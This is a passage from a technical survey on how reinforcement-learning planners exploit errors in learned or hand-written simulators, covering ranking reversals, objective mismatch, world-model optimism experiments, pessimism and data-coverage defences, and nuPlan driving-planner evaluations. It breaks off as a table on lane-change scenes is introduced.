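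### Why a planner may not find the reversal

The proof uses both gradients to find a reversed pair. A planner has only the simulated gradient, and it moves in the direction that raises the simulated return fastest. In the example, this means raising both probabilities together, and raising each by ten percentage points adds 20 points in the simulator and 22 in reality. Whenever the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, a small enough step in this direction also improves the real return, even though a reversed pair lies close by.

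The risk is probably greater late in training. By then the planner has already made most of the improvements that work in both environments, and the simulated gradient is so small that the simulator's errors can determine its direction. The theorem implies that every imperfect simulator is sometimes misleading, but not that a particular planner will end up with a worse policy.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. A neural network with fewer adjustable numbers than there are action probabilities to set can't vary them all independently, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set. One could usually still find a reversal among those policies with the gradient argument, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

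### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. A reversal now counts only if one policy is better by more than ε points in reality and worse by more than ε points in the simulator. They prove that no such reversal exists if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is no longer than the safe horizon

H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

As before, δ is the largest transition error and each step earns between 0 and 1 points. If the simulator and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε, the errors in the two policies' scores add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. The tight simulation lemma limits each error, and H is the horizon at which that limit equals ε.

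With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 gives H = 11 and an error of 0.0001 gives H = 101, so cutting the error a hundredfold makes the horizon about nine times longer. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore needs a transition error of no more than about 0.0001 in every situation. A developer who tolerates larger reversals can plan further ahead. With ε = 10, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of about 37 steps instead of 11.

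The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the robot can keep to the left or the right side of a corridor. In the simulator, the left side is safe and the right side has a 1% chance per step of jamming the robot permanently. In reality, the right side is safe and the left side has that risk. With γ = 0.99, keeping left earns 100 points in the simulator and about 50 in reality, while keeping right earns about 50 in the simulator and 100 in reality. Errors of one percentage point in the jamming probabilities therefore reverse the ranking of two plans whose returns differ by about half the maximum.

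Reversals in a particular simulator can be much smaller than the formula's limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the formula with the actual reversals in a task with three states and γ = 0.9, using policies controlled by a single number. For one pair of models with δ = 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66 points, against a theoretical limit of 8.79. For another with δ = 0.64, it was 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. The pair with the larger error had the smaller reversal, so δ is a poor guide to the size of the reversal in a given case. It is also hard to measure, because it is a maximum over all situations and actions, so one badly modelled storeroom can set δ for a whole building even if the robot never enters it.

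A developer who can't improve the simulator can shorten the planning horizon instead. Jiang and colleagues recommended this in 2015 for planners with little data. But the planner then gives less weight to later rewards. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a delivery 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a learned simulator to predict the next state as accurately as possible on recorded data, then use it to find a policy with a high return. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call the difference between these two aims "objective mismatch". Because the aims differ, a more accurate simulator does not necessarily produce a better planner.

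Researchers tested 1,000 models of the cart-pole task and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward that a planner earned by using it. The more accurate models tended to earn more when the researchers measured accuracy on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when they measured it on data from the whole range of possible states.

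They then took a cart-pole model that earned 176 points and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. Changing only the last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 and slightly improved accuracy on the validation data. The planned movements looked much the same as before except for a spike at one time step. Because they searched for this failure deliberately, the result proves that a model can be accurate and still lead to worse plans, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

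An inaccurate simulator can still be good for planning. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that a planner may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but is perfect for planning.

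*Search or Scoring?* (2026) measures which prediction errors affect the choice of plan. It covers 336 combinations of task and model, with 30 candidate action sequences in each, and compares the predicted cost of each sequence with its actual cost when carried out. About half of the squared error was common to all the candidates for a task, so it couldn't affect the choice between them, but the remaining error often did. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual costs was 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and it was below 0.3 in 29% of the combinations.

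A model's total error can also hide the errors that matter. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a model with noise in a variable that the planner needs in order to head for the correct goal. The planner succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The total error didn't reflect this variation in outcomes.

Accuracy still matters, however. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports experiments that scale a model's response by a factor β. On a reaching task, cutting β from 1 to 0.5 made the five-step predictions less accurate but the planner more successful. Cutting it to 0 worsened both the predictions and the planner's success rate in all nine settings. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), further training raised the planner's success rate in 9 of 13 configurations. The gains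 were modest. The clearest was 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 6.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews many attempts to train simulators on objectives closer to the planner's own goal. Two newer methods differ mainly in what they use from the real system. One uses the policy's real score, and the other uses the places where the simulator's predictions are worst.

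### Tuning the simulator on real performance

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, argue that simulator accuracy is only a proxy for what the developer wants. In their method, an inner loop trains a policy in the simulator, and an outer loop runs that policy in the real system and adjusts the simulator's settings to raise the real return. The aim is a simulator in which the best action in every situation is also the best action in reality. This requirement is much weaker than ranking all policies correctly, so a simulator can meet it and still be exploitable.

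The outer loop needs to know how a change in the simulator would change the trained policy. With ξ for the simulator's settings and θ for the policy's numbers, as before, let g(θ, ξ) be the gradient that training follows. Training stops where g = 0. If ξ changes slightly, θ has to shift by just enough to keep g at zero, so

dθ/dξ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂g/∂ξ.

Multiplying this by the effect of θ on the real return gives the effect of ξ on the real return. Suppose that raising the simulated grip by 0.1 would make the trained robot brake 8 cm later, and that each centimetre reduces the return in the building by half a point. The robot would lose 4 points, so the outer loop lowers the grip instead. BayRn, the method from Muratore and colleagues, also chooses simulators by their real results, but it doesn't calculate this gradient.

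The 2025 tests used a problem with three states and a one-dimensional linear system, each with five randomly chosen simulators. The real return converged in both. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), the training curve for the three-state problem covers about 6,000 rounds, each with 1,000 steps in the "real" environment, or roughly six million steps in total.

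The 2026 paper also tests a drone that has to hover at a target. The simulator initially set the drone's mass to half its true value, and a policy trained in it hovered in the wrong place. After the simulator was tuned, the drone performed almost optimally, although the simulated mass still differed from the true 33 grams. Fine-tuning the policy directly on "real" data also narrowed the gap. The "real" drone was a second copy of the same simulator with different settings, so the experiment couldn't test the method on errors the simulator can't represent. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on such errors. They also note that it finds only a local optimum and requires the simulator and the real system to describe situations in the same way.

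A simulator tuned like this may also be less useful for other tasks. The wrong mass setting could produce good hovering but poor forecasts of how the drone will carry a load. Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the simulator that predicts best among those that produce equally good policies.

### Training the simulator against an error-seeking policy

Dann and colleagues want the simulator to be accurate for any policy that a planner might try. They set up a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The simulator they are looking for achieves

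min over simulators of [max over policies of |real return − simulated return|].

Reducing this number also limits reversals. If the largest difference is 2 points, one policy cannot score more than 2 points higher than another in the simulator and more than 2 points lower in reality, for the same reason as in the proof of the safe horizon.

Searching for the worst policy directly takes a lot of computation, so Dann and colleagues instead train a data-collecting policy whose reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. They measure this error as the average distance the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. The policy learns to go where the simulator is least accurate, and the data it collects there are used in the next round of training. The largest difference in returns is then at most γL times the highest total error that such a policy can collect,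 where L limits how sharply the predicted value changes between neighbouring states.

The substitute loses some of the original game's advantage because it counts even prediction errors that don't affect the return. If the simulator can't reproduce the television's static, the data-collecting policy may spend its time in front of the screen.

One experiment used five control tasks, with initial data that under-represented difficult situations such as foot contacts and joint limits. In those situations, the new method's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than a standard simulator's. On the pendulum task, the new method had a higher average error (0.076 against 0.055) but a lower error in difficult situations (0.081 against 0.178), so a developer choosing by average accuracy would have picked the standard simulator. The comparison is tilted towards the new method, though, because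 the standard simulator had only the initial data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new objective and how much from well-targeted extra data.

In another experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods one million steps in the environment, and the standard method used a reward-seeking policy to collect its data. They then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. Those trained in the standard method's simulators did well only at balancing a pole, and failed at swinging it up and at the pendulum and reaching tasks.

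The "real" environment was again software, and its tasks were so small that a million steps might be enough to learn them without a simulator. With a physical robot, collecting the data could also be dangerous, because the policy has to visit the places where the simulator predicts badly, such as a freshly mopped landing at the top of the stairs in an office building.

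## Experiments with planners that use learned world models

A developer can check whether a planner relies on its model's errors by running its plans in the real environment and comparing the reward with the model's prediction. In such tests, one policy scored more than ten times as much in its learned model as in the real game, while other planners showed hardly any gap.

### Predicted and delivered returns

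Researchers first train a world model on recordings from an environment. A planner searches for a good sequence of actions inside the model, and the researchers record the return the model predicts for it. They then run the sequence in the original environment from the same starting point and add up the rewards. The plan's optimism is the predicted return minus the actual return.

To detect model exploitation, researchers need to measure how much the world model overrates both the plan chosen by search and plans picked without search. Overrating the chosen plan doesn't prove exploitation by itself, because an error shared by every plan doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. If the delivery robot's world model overrates random routes by 3 points and the chosen route by 9, the search accounts for 6 of those 9 points.

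In all the experiments below, the original environment is also software, such as a video game or a physics simulator. Researchers can therefore reset it to exactly the same state and try one plan after another. But the experiments only compare a learned simulator with a hand-written one, so they can't reveal the effects of anything both leave out, such as a worn gear.

### A policy trained inside a learned video game

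Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

They built the copy from 10,000 episodes of random play. One neural network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and a second predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a simple controller so that it survived as long as possible in the copy. The second network predicts a probability distribution, and the copy draws each next frame from it at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. The table gives the average scores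 at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the copy | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the policies from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. A developer who went by the scores in the copy would have picked the policy from temperature 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the real game.

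*World Models* (2018), the longer version of the paper, explains the failure. The predicted distribution has several peaks, such as one where a monster shoots and another where it does not. At a temperature of 0.10, the samples never reached the peaks where fireballs form, so the monsters in the learned model did not shoot, whatever the player did, and the policy had nothing to dodge.

This is a bad simulator more than a case of model exploitation, because almost any policy would have survived in it. Ha and Schmidhuber saw clearer exploitation in their early experiments, where the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some episodes. It could also put out fireballs as they formed. Exploiting the model was easier because the policy received the second network's internal state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game's memory.

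Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back, because the draws now reached the less likely peaks of the distribution. It also made tricks less reliable, since a movement that put out a fireball on one draw might fail on another. At a temperature of 1.15, the copy was harder than the real game, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in the copy. At 1.30, the copy was too hard for the policy to learn as much, although its scores in the real game varied less. Jakobi and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their small robot in 1995, when a moderate amount of noise worked better than none or twice as much.

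Finding the best temperature requires scores from the real game, so this defence needs some access to that game. The figure of 1,092 is also probably a little too high, because it is the highest of five noisy averages.

### What happens during a long search

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how optimism changes as a planner searches. The experiments used H-JEPA, a world model that predicts compressed descriptions of images at three time scales. Its planner works by gradient search. It calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal, shifts all the actions slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats this up to 90 times.

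The task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. At 720 saved moments, the researchers executed the plans that the search had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 updates, resetting the simulator each time. They measured the error as the squared distance between the state the robot reached and its current subgoal, in the model's compressed coordinates. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 updates, then changed little, to 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The error the model predicted kept falling, and the gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

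A short equation explains why. Write C_real for the real error of a plan, C_pred for the predicted error, and ε = C_real − C_pred for the optimism. The search moves in the direction

−∇C_pred = −∇C_real + ∇ε,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the actions. The first term on the right reduces the real error, and the second increases the optimism. The second term comes to dominate once the real improvements run out, which fits the earlier argument that a simulator's errors do most harm late in an optimisation.

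Liu and colleagues then kept the model fixed and varied the source of the plans. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: gradient search, recorded action sequences that began in similar states, and a generator. The generator was a network trained on the recordings to propose actions that lead from a given state to a given goal.

| Source of the plans | Average optimism | Rank correlation of predicted and real error | How often the model picked the best of eight | Real error of the plan it picked |
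|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 17.4 | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recordings | 1.9 | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Generator | 1.2 | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

A random pick would be the best of eight 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were useless for choosing between the results of gradient search. This may be partly because the eight searches ended in plans of nearly equal quality, which would be hard for any model to rank. But that wouldn't explain why the model overrated the search results by 17.4 and the recorded plans by only 1.9. This difference is good evidence that the search was exploiting the model's errors.

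In reality, the search results still had a lower error than the recordings, 24.3 against 30.1. As with the optimiser's curse, a choice can be reasonable even when its forecast is badly wrong.

Liu and colleagues' planner, CriticJEPA, searches much less. The generator supplies a set of plans, an optional stage improves each one with a few gradient updates, and the model picks one. A penalty for moving away from the original proposal keeps the updates small. Across three independently trained world models, the original gradient planner solved 67.6% of the standard maze tasks. Picking from generated plans solved 78.7%, and picking from a smaller set after five updates solved 89.1% with about a twenty-sixth of the original planner's computation. In a separate test on one world model, the success rate rose from 84.0% with no updates to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty.

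Some of this gain comes from better starting plans, so it doesn't measure the damage from exploitation alone. The method also largely limits the planner to routes similar to those in its recordings, because the generator is trained on them.

### Tests that found little exploitation

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compares four planners on two tasks in which a simulated robot must drive to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Two planners try many random action sequences and concentrate on the best ones. The third uses gradients to build a simple approximation of the model around the current plan, solves for a new plan using that approximation, and repeats the process from there. The fourth uses the same gradient method but can start from a sampled plan.

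The plans covered only 10, 20 or 30 steps, so a learned value estimate represented the rewards after that. Younger subtracted the discounted return the robot then received, using only moments with at least 299 steps left. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards beyond that point carry less than 5% of the total weight.

Every planner was optimistic, by an average of 2.05 to 2.19 points for 10-step plans, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20-step plans, and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. These errors are large, since the planners averaged less than 3 points for a whole episode. Plan length may not have caused the increase, because each length had its own world model. Younger attributes the optimism to the value estimate, which is deliberately biased during training towards the better outcomes in the data.

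The gradient planner with the sampled start was about as optimistic as the two sampling planners. At 30 steps, its optimism was 0.02 to 0.05 points higher than theirs, but the uncertainty ranges for these differences included zero. The gradient planner without a sampled start was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps, but the least optimistic at 10. Younger finds no evidence that combining gradients with a sampled start exploits the model more than sampling alone does.

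This doesn't contradict the CriticJEPA experiment, because Liu and colleagues compared plans selected by a search with plans that weren't, whereas Younger compared one kind of search with another. The sampling planners also searched extensively, trying 65,536 sequences in each of six rounds for the shortest plans. All four planners could be exploiting the model to a similar degree, and Younger's experiment wouldn't show it.

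A second result from Younger is more reassuring about the risk that a planner will exploit its model by finding plans that only look safe. The model predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners try to keep that distance above a safety margin. With margins of at least 10 cm, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came shortly after a plan that already broke the margin in the model, so few followed a plan that the model had wrongly predicted to be safe.

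In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on only one task, Acrobot Swingup, in which a motor at the middle joint of a two-part pendulum has to swing it upright. They found little optimism, with only small differences between predicted and actual returns over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the planning horizon was short enough to keep the predictions accurate and that replanning at every step compensated for errors, but they caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

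Their planner also searches very little. It takes five action sequences from a trained policy and improves each with a single gradient step, which requires 75 evaluations of the model per decision. Two older planners in the same comparison need 120,000. In the CriticJEPA experiment, only the early updates helped in reality, so a planner that stops after one update has little chance to exploit the model's errors.

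Errors in learned models don't always lead to overestimates, either. On a harder task involving a simulated running dog with 38 controls, Spieler and Behnke found that the value estimates of an existing planner, TD-MPC2, were too high early in training and too low by the end.

### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

A rollout is a sequence of steps simulated in the model. One defence is to keep rollouts short, for example by simulating a few steps from one recorded state and then restarting from another. Errors then have less time to accumulate, and the planner has fewer chances to leave the region that the data covers. The safe horizon described earlier gives a theoretical reason for keeping rollouts short.

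Short rollouts leave out later consequences. A car that enters a junction at the wrong moment may not be in trouble until several seconds later. Planners usually compensate by adding a value estimate for everything beyond the last simulated step, but this estimate is also learned and can be wrong, as in Younger's tests. Planning with very short rollouts can be worse than not planning. Spieler and Behnke tested an older planner that looks only one step ahead, and on three of four tasks it scored lower than the plain policy of Dreamer, a method that trains policies inside a world model. In Younger's tests, every planner was safer with longer plans, although the world model also changed, which may have contributed.

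A planner can also replan frequently, carrying out only the first action or the first few before it observes the result and searches again. If the real floor is more slippery than the model predicts, the planner observes the difference after one step instead of twenty. But replanning can't undo a collision, and each new search can exploit the model's errors again. The H-JEPA planner replanned after at most 10 steps, and its predictions were too optimistic even within those steps.

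Repeated searches also take time. Younger's combined planner needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision for 10-step plans and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds for longer ones, which is too slow for a car that needs a new command every tenth of a second.

Replanning can cause failures even when the model is good, if the planner scores its plans at the wrong moment. Suppose the delivery robot plans 20 steps, carries out 5 and then replans. If the score depends only on where the robot will be at step 20, a plan that waits for 5 steps and then hurries can score as well as one that sets off immediately. The robot could wait every time and never arrive.

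Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that this kind of scoring can make a usable model look bad. They restored performance on two standard tasks, PushT and TwoRoom, by scoring the predicted state at the last step the planner would actually execute. Adding up costs along the whole plan recovered much of the lost performance on a broader set of tasks.

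Neither change was enough on a deceptive version of TwoRoom, where moving closer to the goal can be a mistake. The best planner that relied on a single score succeeded in 26.5% of episodes. Planners that chose intermediate waypoints and left the movements between them to a local controller succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Looking up the nearest recorded example also worked well, so planning may have contributed little to the improvement. A low delivered return therefore does not by itself show that a world model is inaccurate.

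### Penalties for uncertain predictions

A search that only minimises the predicted distance to a goal is not constrained to stay near the recorded data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a plan can have a better predicted score than a recorded one because its actions, or the states it passes through, lie outside the data. One remedy is to penalise such plans.

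Developers often estimate a world model's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. The planner averages the predictions and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

For example, suppose five models predict returns of 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 for a shortcut through an unfamiliar lobby, and 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 for the usual corridor. The averages are 10 and 8, so a planner without a penalty takes the shortcut. The standard deviations are 4 and about 0.6. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the shortcut scores 6 and the corridor about 7.4, so the robot takes the corridor.

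The same idea works for training. While a policy learns inside the model, the training program subtracts the penalty from the reward at every simulated step, so the policy learns to avoid states where the models' predictions differ. Other methods keep the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. Researchers call both approaches pessimistic.

If the shortcut really is worth 10 points, the pessimistic robot loses 2 points on every delivery and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. The penalty also does not prevent errors that all the models share. Whether disagreement between the models is a reliable warning is a separate question.

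The size of the penalty matters too. Spieler and Behnke multiply the average of several value estimates by their standard deviation and subtract 1% of the result as a penalty. Removing it from their planner made little difference on three of four test tasks. On the fourth, pressing a button, the success rate rose from 67% to 100%, though this is based on only three training runs.

Adding the penalty to TD-MPC2, which plans by sampling, cut its average score on eight humanoid robot tasks from 761 to 166. Almost all of the loss came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. This may be because the penalty multiplies two quantities that both grow with the rewards, so it quadruples if all the value estimates double. The reaching task has by far the largest returns.

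### Wider training coverage

Developers can train the model on more unfamiliar situations instead of keeping the planner away from them. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving. A planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates, as the optimiser's curse predicts, and the data often doesn't cover these plans. Recordings of competent driving contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting what happens if the car brakes too late.

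SAFER therefore stages mistakes in a simulator. Some of the drivers are half-trained policies, and others have random noise added to their steering and pedals. Scripted events keep the throttle on when a good driver would brake, but they begin only while the car could still stop. Each episode continues until the consequences appear. An expert policy labels every step with the action it would have taken and an estimate of the situation's value.

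A model trained on recordings of mistakes could also wrongly learn that braking makes a crash more likely, because drivers often brake hard just before one. During training, SAFER compares each recorded sequence with a copy in which the vehicle brakes harder, and penalises the model if it predicts a higher risk for the copy.

When driving, the planner plans 1.6 seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second. In each of two rounds, it scores 135 candidate plans by their predicted return minus a penalty for predicted collision risk. It also continues to learn from its own driving, which includes situations that the staged drivers never reached. Half of each training batch comes from the new driving and half from the original data, so that the model retains what it learned earlier. The value estimate stays fixed, because only the expert can supply the correct values for training it.

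In the CARLA simulator, SAFER completed 95% of its routes on average and earned 0.77 reward per step. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, it earned 53.4 points per episode in regular traffic and 49.0 in traffic designed to be dangerous. Qu and colleagues report that these were the highest scores among the methods they compared. The scores measure how well the car drives, so they don't isolate how much the model overrates its plans. In CARLA, the planner received an exact overhead view of the road and the other vehicles, which a real car doesn't have.

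The method needs drivers that can crash without causing harm and an expert that can judge any situation, including ones it would never get into. Qu and colleagues suggest that a proving ground with a safety driver could replace the simulator. While the method relies on a simulator, the world model learns the simulator's errors along with the consequences of bad driving. Qu and colleagues build on a method for real robots that addresses these errors by updating the model's dynamics with data from the physical machine.

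*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) examines why gradient search often fails in learned models and finds that more data alone does not solve the problem. This is another case of objective mismatch, since the planner searches through action sequences that may look nothing like those in the recordings.

When new recordings are too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to recognise the model's mistakes. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing a person two simulated sequences and asking which is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success might prefer a simulated robot that reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall to one that takes seven steps to go round, and so reinforce the error.

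The training program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the steps of each sequence. The difference between the two totals determines how likely the model is to rank the first sequence higher, and training adjusts the model until its rankings match the labels. RENEW concentrates the questions on situations where the models in an ensemble make different predictions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on small mazes, with models that had each learned from 500 recorded steps. In the 10 × 10 maze, the share of steps that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% after 1,600 labels with RENEW, and to 93.2% after the same number of labels on uniformly chosen situations. In the 20 × 20 maze, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with uniform choice. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while uniform choice made it worse.

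Each label carries little information, so the basic version of the method needed around a million labels to learn a model from scratch that was as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded steps. The labels also came from a program that knew the true rules of each environment, whereas human judges would make mistakes. The maze experiments measured prediction accuracy and disagreement within the ensemble but did not run a planner in the repaired models. A model that is right about 97% of steps could still wrongly include a gap in a wall, and a planner looking for the shortest route would be likely to use it.

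## Driving planners when the simulated traffic, city or steering changes

In the world-model experiments, hand-written simulators stood in for reality, but these simulators also have errors. Researchers can look for a planner's dependence on such errors by keeping the planner fixed, changing one part of the simulator and measuring how much the planner's score changes. In driving, they have changed the behaviour of other cars, the city and the car's response to its controls. Many of the planners tested learned by imitating recordings of human drivers. CaRL instead learned by trial and error in a simulator, and it usually coped with the changes better than the imitators.

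### How nuPlan scores a planner

Most of this work uses nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator. The dataset contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). The simulator recreates a moment from a recording, and the planner then controls the recording car for 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, so the test measures only its decisions.

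Each scene's score is a weighted average multiplied by penalties:

score = 100 × penalties × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C)/16.

T measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision, P is its progress relative to the human driver's, S is compliance with the speed limit and C is comfort. All four lie between 0 and 1. The penalties are factors that equal 1 if nothing goes wrong. They fall to 0 if the car leaves the road or barely moves, and to 0 or 0.5 if it causes a collision or drives against traffic. For example, a car that makes 80% of the human's progress, with full marks on the other three measures and no penalties, scores 100 × (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 94. If it causes a collision with another vehicle, it scores 0. The average over many scenes therefore depends heavily on how many score zero.

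The surrounding cars either replay their recorded movements or react. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, point out flaws in both options. Replayed cars are too aggressive, and reacting cars, which use the intelligent driver model (IDM), are too passive. The model sets each car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)ᵟ − (s*/s)²],

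where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safety margin. The constants a and δ set how strongly the car accelerates and how it eases off near its target speed. If the gap shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term equals 4 and the car brakes at a rate of at least 3a.

The formula has no term for adjacent lanes. If the planner's car edges sideways to signal a lane change, the car behind it in the next lane does not react. Once the planner's car is in that lane, the gap s may drop instantly from 50 metres to 5, and the other car brakes hard. The reacting cars also keep to the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in both modes, because nuPlan's designers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

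### Predicting a driver and driving well

Before closed-loop tests became common, researchers often relied on open-loop comparisons with human drivers. Dauner and colleagues showed that the planner that does better on one kind of test can do worse on the other.

PDM-Closed is a planner built from hand-written rules. It combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to make 15 plans, simulates each for four seconds and picks the best. PDM-Open is a small neural network trained to predict the human driver's path. It receives only the centreline of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other vehicles.

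On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 42 out of 100 in the open-loop test and 92 in the closed-loop test with reacting cars. PDM-Open scored 86 and 54. (On a poster of the same work, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, the open-loop score of PDM-Closed is 44.)

A rule-based planner may choose a different lane from the human driver and drive along it safely, which counts as a large error in the open-loop test. By contrast, PDM-Open predicted the correct lane in one scene, but once it controlled the car, its small errors accumulated and it drifted off the road. When Dauner and colleagues reduced the maximum acceleration of a simple IDM planner from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

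A developer who chose by the open-loop score would pick PDM-Open, which doesn't avoid other cars because it has no data about them. But the closed-loop score of PDM-Closed may also overstate how well it drives. PDM-Closed compares its 15 plans by simulating the car with the same controller and motion model as nuPlan, then scoring the results with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's. Karnchanachari and colleagues raise a related concern that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the surrounding cars follow a formula similar to its own.

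### Learned traffic in place of simple rules

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, tested how much these scores depend on the simple traffic. They replaced the IDM cars with SMART, a neural network trained on 150,000 nuPlan scenes to predict how road users move. SMART takes account of vehicles in all lanes and selects each vehicle's next half-second of motion from a fixed set of short movements, much as a language model selects the next word. Over eight seconds, its cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars.

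The study tests 13 planners and a replay of the recorded human's path. On Val14, the learned traffic lowered the scores of 12 planners by 2 to 8 points and left the IDM planner's score unchanged. PDM-Closed fell from 93 to 89 and CaRL from 93 to 90. On average, planners that only imitate recordings lost 5.2 points, hybrids of learning and rules lost 3.3, and rule-based planners lost 2.

The pattern changed on Test14-hard, a set of 280 harder scenes. On average, the imitators lost 2.8 points there, the hybrids 4.8 and the rule-based planners 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that rules keep driving stable in ordinary scenes but can't capture the negotiation between drivers that a tight merge requires.

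They conclude that testing with IDM traffic overestimates performance and distorts rankings. Their tables support the first claim better than the second. On both sets the order of the planners barely changed, and only planners with similar scores swapped places. CaRL and PDM-Closed, for example, tied on Val14 with IDM traffic and were one point apart with SMART. Most of the error was common to the planners, so a developer choosing between them would usually have picked the same one with either kind of traffic.

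The human replay also lost 4 points on Val14 and 5 on Test14-hard. The replay follows a fixed path and can't exploit passive traffic, so some of the planners' losses may have a simpler cause, such as learned cars getting in the way more often. But the planners' scores fell most on safe time gaps, progress, comfort and collisions, which all depend on other drivers, and IDM cars tend to leave large gaps and yield early. Compliance with the speed limit hardly changed.

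In some scenes, the simple IDM traffic had made planners look worse than they were. After the switch to SMART traffic, scores fell less, or even rose, in lane changes, in turns from a standstill and at pick-up points. SMART cars can respond to a car moving across from the next lane, while IDM cars react too late. The problem is greatest when the planner also uses IDM, because neither side takes account of the adjacent lane. In such scenes, switching the traffic to SMART raised the IDM planner's score by up to 12%.

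### Lane changes in dense traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues also used the 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to create rare and difficult situations. Ten of the scenes have light traffic, ten medium and ten dense. The table gives some of the planners' scores, first with IDM cars and then with SMART cars.
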